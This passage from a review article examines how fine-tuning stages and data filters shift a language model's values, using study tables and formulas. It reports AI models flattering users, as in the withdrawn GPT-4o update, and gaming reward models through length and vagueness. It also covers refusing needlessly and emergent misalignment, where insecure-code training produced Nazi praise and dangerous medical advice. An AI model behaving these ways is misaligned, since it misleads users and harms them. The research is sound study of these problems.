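|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

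WildChat made this model more neutral on all eleven topics. Alpaca had a weaker effect, and on the death penalty it slightly reduced support.

With WildChat, the model's values shifted early in fine-tuning. The drift time was 0.09 for nearly every topic and stance. The researchers saved only about a dozen copies of the model per run, and 0.09 is roughly the first, so the shift may have happened even sooner. WildChat has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca, but its size alone doesn't explain the shift. By the first saved copy, the model had seen only 64,000 WildChat examples, compared with about 140,000, counting repeats, over the whole Alpaca run.

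A better explanation is who wrote the responses. WildChat's responses come from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Asked whether abortion should be legal and free in all circumstances, the base Llama 3B answered that it should be legal and free only in the first three months. After SFT on WildChat, it answered that it had no personal opinions and described both positions. After SFT on Alpaca, it answered yes. Most of WildChat's neutral examples are refusals, so much of what the model learned from SFT here was GPT-3.5's tendency to decline.

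### Why common preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the fine-tuned models, with two widely used preference datasets of 60,908 pairs each. UltraFeedback contains model responses rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains responses compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

They describe the resulting drift as minimal, but their UltraFeedback results only partly support that description. The table shows how the neutral share changed in Llama 3B, first during SFT on WildChat and then during each form of preference optimisation.

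| Topic | SFT | PPO after SFT | DPO after SFT | SimPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

On abortion, SFT clearly had a larger effect than preference optimisation. On climate action, SimPO removed almost all the neutrality that SFT had added and raised support by 0.27, a larger increase than Alpaca produced on any topic. A fairer conclusion would be that preference optimisation mostly preserved the larger SFT shifts and sometimes reversed the smaller ones.

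The researchers explain the weak effect by a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected responses express much the same values. They measured the gap as the distance between the two responses' stance distributions. If one response has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for support, neutral and oppose, and the other has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is

$$\sqrt{(0.7-0.6)^2+(0.2-0.3)^2+(0.1-0.1)^2} \approx 0.14$$

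Two responses that take firm and opposite sides are 1.41 apart. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF have a distance near zero because their responses differ in style or tone rather than in the side they take, so these pairs provide little training signal to change the model's stance.

### Widening the value gap

To test whether the small gap in the data explained the small shift in the model, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the eleven topics and had Qwen2.5-72B write two responses to each, one as a strong supporter of the position in question and one as a strong opponent. In one version of the dataset the supportive response was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

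The next table covers Llama 3B after SFT on WildChat. The first number in each cell is the rise in support when training favoured support, and the second is the rise in opposition when training favoured opposition.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
| Climate action | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
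| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.14 | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

DPO can therefore override SFT. It took longer than SFT, usually about half the run, but on abortion it moved the model further. After DPO, the model's response to the same question about free and legal abortion changed from professing no opinions to supporting access with no restrictions.

*Value Drifts* more cautiously describes DPO as amplifying stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifting the others. The main text illustrates this with a figure of 0.46 for immigration, which it labels a change in support, but the appendix shows that the figure is the rise in opposition. "Partly" fits immigration, but not abortion or the death penalty, where opposition rose by 0.90 and 0.81 in a model that had been largely neutral.

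The paper's explanation for the PPO results is that PPO penalizes moving away from the reference model, but this penalty did not always prevent drift. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on progressive economic policies. It is unclear which model these figures describe, because the appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3B and Qwen 4B, and at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

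The three methods also used different settings. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 0.00001, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. The researchers took these settings from earlier work on each method, so the comparison reflects common practice. But it can't show how much of DPO's stronger effect comes from the method and how much from the larger updates.

Later work found that the value gap also matters in existing preference datasets. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs where one response clearly fits a given value better. They collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values but could not find enough for another 17. They then ran DPO on four base models after SFT on value-neutral data. Training on a single value consistently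 moved the models towards it. A dataset can therefore have little effect on a model's values when used in full, yet contain subsets that change them.

### What balanced data can undo

In the synthetic experiment, every pair on a topic favoured the same side. A dataset can also have a large gap in each pair but no overall direction, if half the pairs favour each side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested such mixtures with American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples with one group's answer from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points.

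Besides SFT and DPO they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with higher rewards. They scored each model by

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match the first and the second group. With 60 Democratic answers, 20 Republican ones and 20 that match neither, agreement with Democrats is 60/80 = 0.75. On questions that the training data covered, the models usually ended up more lopsided than their data. A set with 70 per cent Democratic answers tended to give a score above 0.7. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

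The researchers tested what later training could undo by using SFT to create eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with Democratic agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.99, and then training each one again. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all eleven to an even score, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. DPO brought the most partisan versions back toward an even score only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other side.

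The loss functions explain the difference. On balanced data, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer half the time, whatever it did before. DPO measures everything relative to the reference model. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

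where $p$ is the share of pairs that prefer A. If $p$ is 0.5, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps the odds it had. If $p$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a modest imbalance in the pairs can produce a very lopsided model.

In the formula, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the factor from 58 to 2.25, so a larger $\beta$ should hold the model closer to the reference. *Value Drifts* describes the same effect for PPO but claims the opposite for DPO, that a smaller $\beta$ means less drift. Its appendix shows the effect only as curves, without numbers. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) takes the usual view that larger values constrain the model too much and smaller ones risk over-optimisation. A short training run could behave differently, since $\beta$ also scales the gradient, but a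 developer should still not lower $\beta$ in the hope of preserving a model's values.

### Gemini after SFT and after the full pipeline

These experiments used models with at most about 30 billion parameters and much simpler training than commercial products get. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested full-scale models. It applied SFT with Gemini's own data mixture to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, then compared the results with the finished products, which had also gone through the later stages.

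The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- In single-prompt dilemmas, an LLM judge decided how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware of being in a test.
- Harmful prompts, and harmless ones that looked harmful, showed how often the model gave unsafe answers or refused needlessly.
- In a programming task with a timing script, the judge looked for cheating.
- Fifty thousand anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio showed how often various behaviours occurred in ordinary use.

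The SFT-only models scored very similarly to the finished products on these tests. The team had not expected this and now regards SFT as a promising place to intervene. It warns against overstating the claim for other model families and says the result may change in future versions of Gemini.

The comparison attributes the behaviour to pre-training and SFT together, without separating their effects. It covers only the end of SFT and the end of the pipeline, so the stages in between could have pushed the model in opposite directions and cancelled out. If an earlier finished Gemini wrote some of the SFT responses, SFT could also pass on what that model had learned from reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that political leanings pass from a teacher model to its student even when the training data contain no explicit opinion questions.

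### Olmo 3 and the refusal confounder

The values of Olmo 3, whose training stages are all public, continued to change after SFT. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measured the value ranking of the 7-billion-parameter instruction model at successive stages. Safety-related values rose during SFT, whose data include explicit safety datasets, and fell during DPO. The final round of reinforcement learning changed the ranking very little.

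Most of the change during DPO happened because Olmo refused less often. A drop in refusals can look like a change in many values at once. For a value such as "intellectual property rights", the response that scores highest is often a refusal, because the request asks the model to copy protected work. Refusals also score highest in many contests that involve child safety or the law. A model that becomes slightly more willing to help will score lower on all these values and higher on others, such as "goal orientation", even if it weighs them as before in every request it would have answered anyway.

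The researchers counted how many of the top-scoring answers for each value were refusals. This refusal score correlated strongly with the value rankings of many leading models, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A ranking of 265 values may therefore mostly reflect how readily a model refuses requests.

They also rewrote the test so that its requests would not provoke refusals. The correlation with the refusal scores weakened but did not disappear, which suggests that the values share some broader tendency towards caution. Olmo's values may still have changed, though less than the original rankings imply. Sun and colleagues could also predict much of the change from the DPO data alone, before any training.

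The stance distribution has a similar weakness, because a flat refusal counts as neutral. Training on WildChat raises neutrality on abortion by 0.73, but part of that rise comes from the same tendency to refuse that raises safety values in Olmo's ranking. Both studies found that SFT taught a model to refuse and that later training could weaken this tendency.

### What reconciles these findings

The value gap explains a good part of the disagreement if it includes differences in willingness to help. UltraFeedback's preferred and rejected responses mostly share a stance, so they have little effect on a model's position on abortion. Olmo's DPO data could have changed the model's ranking without any political slant, as long as the preferred responses complied with doubtful requests slightly more often than the rejected ones.

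The gap between the preferred and rejected responses doesn't always predict how a model's values will change, however. When the researchers trained Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, safety-related values fell, even though the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones. The preferred responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The source of the responses therefore matters in preference optimisation as well as in SFT. Pairs written by weaker or less cautious models can make a careful model less careful, even when the safer response is preferred.

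A model's existing behavior also affects how easily DPO changes it. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 16,000 of Olmo's pairs, which kept the size of the gap between them the same. Training on the swapped pairs made the model safer and changed its values more than training with the original labels did. It was easier to strengthen the caution from SFT than to weaken it. This fits the claim in *Value Drifts* that DPO amplifies existing leanings, although the large swings on abortion show that the tendency has limits.

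Reinforcement learning changed Olmo's values so little because its rewards came from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which don't favor one value over another. In the experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, GRPO rewarded particular opinions and did move the models' leanings. The finding that reinforcement learning leaves values unchanged therefore applies only to pipelines with certain kinds of rewards. Whether the choice of rewards also explains the Gemini result depends on what Gemini's later stages reward.

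None of these explanations accounts for SimPO's large effect on climate action with ordinary UltraFeedback data, where both the value gap and the updates were small. The results for Gemini and Olmo 3 also differ on safety behaviour, and the tests are too dissimilar to show whether the models or the measurements are responsible. A more basic problem is that SFT came first in all these studies. It started from a base model that expressed a loose mixture of opinions, while every later stage started from a model whose responses already followed set patterns. Running preference optimisation directly on a base model would show how much of SFT's influence comes simply from going first.

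### Values that fine-tuning may be unable to move

Later training may sometimes fail to change values shaped by early training. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that for some of their partisan models, no mixture of opinions in a final GRPO stage restored an even score. GRPO updates a model using differences in reward among its sampled answers, and a very one-sided model produces almost no differences. If a model gives the Republican answer 1 per cent of the time and GRPO samples eight answers per question, all eight will be the same in 92 per cent of cases, and the model learns nothing from them. The sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO preserved the original leaning most strongly, probably because DPO had already made the model very confident.

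Early leanings were also harder to change after fine-tuning. The researchers took models that all leaned Republican after two stages and tried to change their answers without retraining them. One intervention, called Override, flipped 10 per cent of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, and 2 per cent in models that already leaned Republican by then. Models with the same final score can therefore differ in how easily their answers are changed.

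These models resisted particular methods, and a second round of SFT did move them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make the stronger claim that some values are beyond the reach of fine-tuning altogether. They took ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, power and tradition, and tried to shift each one in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of the 20 combinations, they looked for the cheapest method that worked:

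| Cheapest method that worked | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | 12 |
| Having the model reason first | 2 |
| Fine-tuning with SFT or DPO | 5 |
| None of these | 1 |

The exception was tradition in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers conclude that only new pre-training could change it, and they describe values in this class as completely immune to partial fine-tuning.

SFT did shift tradition in that model, by 0.227, just short of the roughly 0.25 that other results in the same table imply a shift needed to count. When the researchers repeated the test on a second dataset, their classifications implied a lower threshold of about 0.2, which the SFT result would have passed. That second test included DPO but not SFT, so it could not show whether SFT would have worked. A larger or better-chosen SFT set might have been enough. The researchers also did not pre-train a new model to check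 that their proposed remedy would do better.

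## What do the criteria for good data favour without saying so?

Whichever stage of fine-tuning moves a model most, its examples have usually passed some test of quality first. Developers keep long answers, answers that a judge scores highly, text that a classifier finds inoffensive, or whatever annotators picked. None of these tests mentions immigration or the family. They still change the values in a dataset if they keep a larger share of the responses on one side than on the other. For a stance $s$,

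$$P(s \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

Suppose 30 per cent of the answers in a pool oppose immigration, and a filter keeps 10 per cent of those but 20 per cent of the rest. The share of opposing answers falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.14), or about 18 per cent.

### Two quality rules and five answers

The question about the migrant centre shows how this can happen. Here are five invented answers, with their length and a mark for how directly each one answers the question:

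| Answer | Position | Words | Directness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the town needs workers and people in danger need shelter | Support | 45 | 4 |
| No, the school and the clinic are already full | Oppose | 40 | 5 |
| A survey of costs and benefits that leaves the decision to residents | Neutral | 310 | 3 |
| Praise for a caring question, then ways to make newcomers welcome | Support | 260 | 2 |
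| A statement that an AI has no opinion on this | Neutral | 15 | 1 |

A developer who keeps the two longest answers gets the survey of costs and benefits, which is neutral, and the advice on welcoming newcomers, which supports the centre. Neither argues against it. A developer who keeps the two most direct answers gets the plain yes and the plain no, but nothing neutral. SFT on the first set would teach the model deliberation and warmth, while SFT on the second would teach it to take a side. Both selection rules are reasonable, and neither developer has expressed a view on migrants.

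### Length

The length rule counts the words or tokens in each response and keeps the longest responses. People use it to get thorough answers, and Zhao and colleagues got a better chat model from the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples than from the full set. But a one-sentence refusal is much shorter than an answer that takes several paragraphs to set out two sides. In WildChat, where most of the neutral answers were refusals, selecting by length would probably remove many of the refusals and keep the neutral answers that set out both sides. This is a prediction, since Zhao and colleagues did not measure stances.

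Preference data can also favour longer answers, even when nobody selects for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning in three settings and found that rewards rose largely because responses got longer. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT models. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had been trained on preference data where longer answers tended to win.

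### The tastes of a judge

An LLM judge or a reward model gives every response a score. The developer then keeps the responses with the highest scores, as Yin and colleagues did for PiKa, or trains the language model to score higher. The score is supposed to stand in for human approval, but it also reflects the judge's own tastes, and training can magnify them. If reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model runs to its optimum, the result is

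$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer has a reward 0.2 higher than another, training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate such preferences in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Four reward models, three LLM judges and, for each pair, three people chose between the two answers. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. A preference for vagueness matters for values because a vague answer about immigration, for example, can avoid taking any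 position that a reader might reject.

Some of these preferences come from the judge's training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data, when only one response used a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4 per cent, but the reward models' preference for it was much stronger. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the judges but did not train a language model on their scores.

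A reward model can also have biases from before it was trained on preference data, because it usually starts as a language model that developers retrain to output a score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

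Christian and colleagues then trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. On another dataset, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 pairs, and a third model family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are very different from real conversations, but two developers with identical preference data and instructions could still select different responses because they started from different base models.

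A reward model trained only on facts can still have a political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four sets of everyday, scientific and encyclopaedic facts from which they had removed the few political examples. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. This slant was strong on labour unions but reversed on taxation and the death penalty. A simple model based only on short word sequences could explain the slant for just one of the four datasets. The slant may also come from associations learned in base training, which the results for Llama and Gemma make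 more plausible.

The evidence that reward models lean left is mixed. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores that seven reward models gave to survey answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education. The method could partly explain this result, since a model that scores every answer almost equally will look most like a group whose members disagree.

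### Toxicity and quality filters

A toxicity filter is meant to remove insults and threats. It uses a classifier to estimate how likely people are to find a text offensive, and drops texts that score above a threshold. Because it responds mainly to wording, it can keep a polite argument for keeping all migrants out but may drop an angry defence of migrants that contains a few swear words.

The classifier also learns from the reactions of the people who labelled its training data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that tweets in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, were more likely to be labelled "offensive". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested detoxification methods that included further training on text a classifier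 had labelled harmless. The detoxified models became worse at predicting African American English and text that mentions minority groups, and the decline was larger than for white-aligned English.

Reward models have a related problem with African American Language. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and translated them into African American Language using grammatical and spelling rules. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better response less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In the mainstream English version, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out "1234", but after translation it scored the refusal lower.

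All 17 models also gave the translated responses lower scores than the originals. But automatic translation can sound unnatural, and a reward model might penalise that instead of the dialect. On pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American one, and two showed no clear preference. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

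A quality filter is a classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a sample its developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used on GPT-3's base training data and applied it to American school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. A fine-tuning set filtered this way would probably contain more of the subjects these students think worth writing about and more of their style.

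### What annotators are asked for and what they choose

Annotators' choices depend partly on their instructions. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic largely let crowd workers decide what helpfulness and harmlessness meant. The labels therefore reflect how those workers understood the instructions. Until recently, a developer could check this only by guessing at a feature they might have favoured and testing for it.

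*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) presents a method that finds the features without such guesses. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the researchers subtract one response's vector from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few building blocks. It has 32 blocks per dataset and uses an average of four for each pair. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a block is very active and describes how the two responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the resulting labels match the block's activity.

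The last step relates each feature to the annotators' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in length. The coefficient $\beta_j$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) shows how the feature relates to the choice between two responses of equal length. In predicting choices, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did.

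Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the changes in win rate, in percentage points, for a response that has the feature:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
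| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |

Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused dangerous requests, while visitors to LMArena, a public website where people vote on pairs of answers, voted against refusals and often for the harmful alternative. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusals. The HH-RLHF annotators also penalised responses that expressed uncertainty, which is hard to explain from their instructions. Annotators who want a useful answer may mark down one that admits ignorance, and a model trained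 on their choices can learn to sound more certain than it should.

In the examples that Movva and colleagues inspected, annotators rejected remarks about sustainability as irrelevant to prompts that had nothing to do with the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the sustainability figure, since three quarters of the annotators for Community Alignment described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model could still learn from these rejections to avoid the subject where it matters.

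Whatever their instructions, annotators can express a preference between values only when the responses they compare differ in values. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that were meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed in content.

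These effects are correlations, but Movva and colleagues tested what happens when the labels change. A reward model trained on LMArena's votes picked the safe response in only 8.9 per cent of safety tests, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature for refusing was strongest and retrained the model. It then picked the safe response 46.2 per cent of the time, and its scores on other abilities stayed about the same.

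### Agreement with the user

Developers collect votes, ratings or clicks to learn which answers people find useful. People often like being agreed with, so data selected this way can favour flattery even though few developers intend it. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label features of response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Whether a response matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether annotators preferred it. When the researchers optimised responses against a reward model trained on human preferences, some of the gain in score came from making responses less truthful.

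Replacing people with LLM judges can strengthen the bias towards flattery. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the more flattering of two answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The four reward models tested chose the more flattering answer less often than people did. The experiment used 100 invented questions in which the user expresses an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy, so the rates may differ in other conversations.

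In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

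A sycophantic model supports the migrant centre when the user sounds hopeful and opposes it when the user sounds worried. The stance distribution is an average, so it can hide this pattern. To see it, a developer has to compare the model's answers to the same question worded with different slants.

### Selecting for a value on purpose

If ordinary criteria carry values by accident, a developer might prefer to select for a value directly. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a developer does this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They pooled four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had a Mistral model list the values each response expresses. For each of 15 values, such as honesty, creativity and privacy, they collected the pairs in which exactly one response expressed the value, and swapped the labels where necessary to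 make that response the preferred one. They then ran DPO on eight models from three families, some base and some already fine-tuned.

Models also picked up values related to the target value. Those that learned creativity also expressed innovation, those that learned justice expressed fairness, and those that learned honesty expressed respect and transparency. The amount of data did not determine how often a value appeared. Justice, with 3,590 pairs, appeared in about half of the answers to prompts on political topics, while curiosity, with 15,758, appeared in 14 per cent. Most values appeared more often with a smaller $\beta$. Fairness, for example, appeared in 82 per cent of answers at 0.01 and 39 per cent at 0.9. This supports the usual view that a larger $\beta$ keeps a model closer to where it started.

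Selecting data for one value also changed behaviour that the selection had not targeted. Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused harmful requests more often. Those trained for violence or deception refused less often, and those trained for creativity refused least, probably because creative responses usually comply with the request, so training on them also teaches compliance. On average, training for each of the 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate the user more, which is close to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes.

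Arora and colleagues measured these side effects in models whose prompts also included an instruction to express the value, which weakens the experiment as evidence about data. In the already fine-tuned Mistral model, training alone raised the average frequency of the target value only from 2.8 to 4.5 per cent. The instruction alone raised it to 42.9 per cent, and the two together raised it to 48.8 per cent. Much of the extra validation could therefore come from the instruction. Some of the value labels were also doubtful. People who checked samples found honesty in 84 per cent of the responses selected for it, but empathy in only 38 per cent.

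### Asserted and described positions

Two texts on the same subject can also differ in how much of a stance they pass on to a model. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested this with 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each of ten features of wording. In one pair, for example, one passage describes freeing animals from ventilation shafts as a "moral duty" and the other uses the word "protocol". For each feature, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on either the 100 passages with the feature or the 100 without it, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

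The test consisted of 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. Both answers used nearly the same words about animals, but only one came down on the side of animal welfare. The preference score is

$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big[\bar{\ell}(a_i) - \bar{\ell}(b_i)\big]$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token, $a_i$ is the answer in favour of animal welfare and $b_i$ is the alternative. The table shows how far the score with a feature exceeded the score without it:

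| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Emotion words, evaluative adjectives and narrative structure had effects of about +0.16 to +0.17 on Llama and much smaller ones on Mistral. Writing in the first person made no difference.

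In most cases the wording affected how much of an existing stance the models kept. Before fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's score was 0.774. Passages with moral vocabulary raised that score to 0.891, while neutral versions lowered it to about 0.72. Passages with emotion words lowered it to 0.656, and the versions without those words lowered it to 0.485.

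Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one. This explanation fits the results for moral vocabulary well, although the passages in the moral vocabulary pair also give different reasons, one warning of cruelty and the other of contamination. It fits the results for certainty less well. One of the certainty pairs differs only in whether sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal's presence or suggest it, which is not a moral position, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama and almost none on Mistral.

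If the pattern holds for larger models and other topics, filtering data for tone also affects a model's values. Favouring neutral, factual prose would keep the information about a subject but remove much of the text that teaches a stance on it. Penalising hedging, as the HH-RLHF annotators in effect did, would strengthen whatever stance the remaining text expresses.

### When the filters are worth having

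The best argument for filters is that they remove real errors. Many of the answers AlpaGasus discarded were wrong or irrelevant, and the model trained on the rest improved. This argument holds when someone can confirm the error without relying on the judge's taste, as with a wrong sum, code that does not run or an answer to a different question. It is weaker for questions like the one about the migrant centre, where a low score may only mean that the judge would have answered differently. Unfiltered data is not neutral either. LMArena's votes came straight from the public, and the reward model trained on them became safer only after Movva and colleagues intervened.

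Filters are also more consistent than people. Arora and colleagues asked three people to look for values in each response, and in 46 per cent of cases the three disagreed about whether it expressed any of the listed values. A single judge applies the same standard to 300,000 responses. But its mistakes all lean in the same direction, so they do not cancel out as the mistakes of many people might.

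A consistent bias is at least easier to measure and correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated amount of jargon, vagueness or another feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, and their general performance stayed the same. But their disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, because the models already favoured flattery less than people did and the retraining made them favour it even less.

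The third consideration is the work involved. Nobody can read millions of examples, but checking a filter requires far fewer. A developer could label 200 answers that support immigration and 200 that oppose it, run the filter, and count how many of each remain. If 40 of the supporting answers and only 20 of the opposing ones remain, the gap of 10 percentage points is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

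## Why can ordinary-looking data change a model's values, and why does filtering often fail?

Counting the answers on each side that survive a filter only works for examples about the topic in question, but fine-tuning can also change a model's values through examples about other topics. When training changes a model's behaviour outside the subject matter of the training data, researchers call the change a side effect. Since 2025 they have found side effects from training on insecure code, outdated bird names and lists of numbers. Anthropic found one in a commercial Claude model, and Google DeepMind found that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait.

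### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Their dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the responses did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the behaviours that followed.

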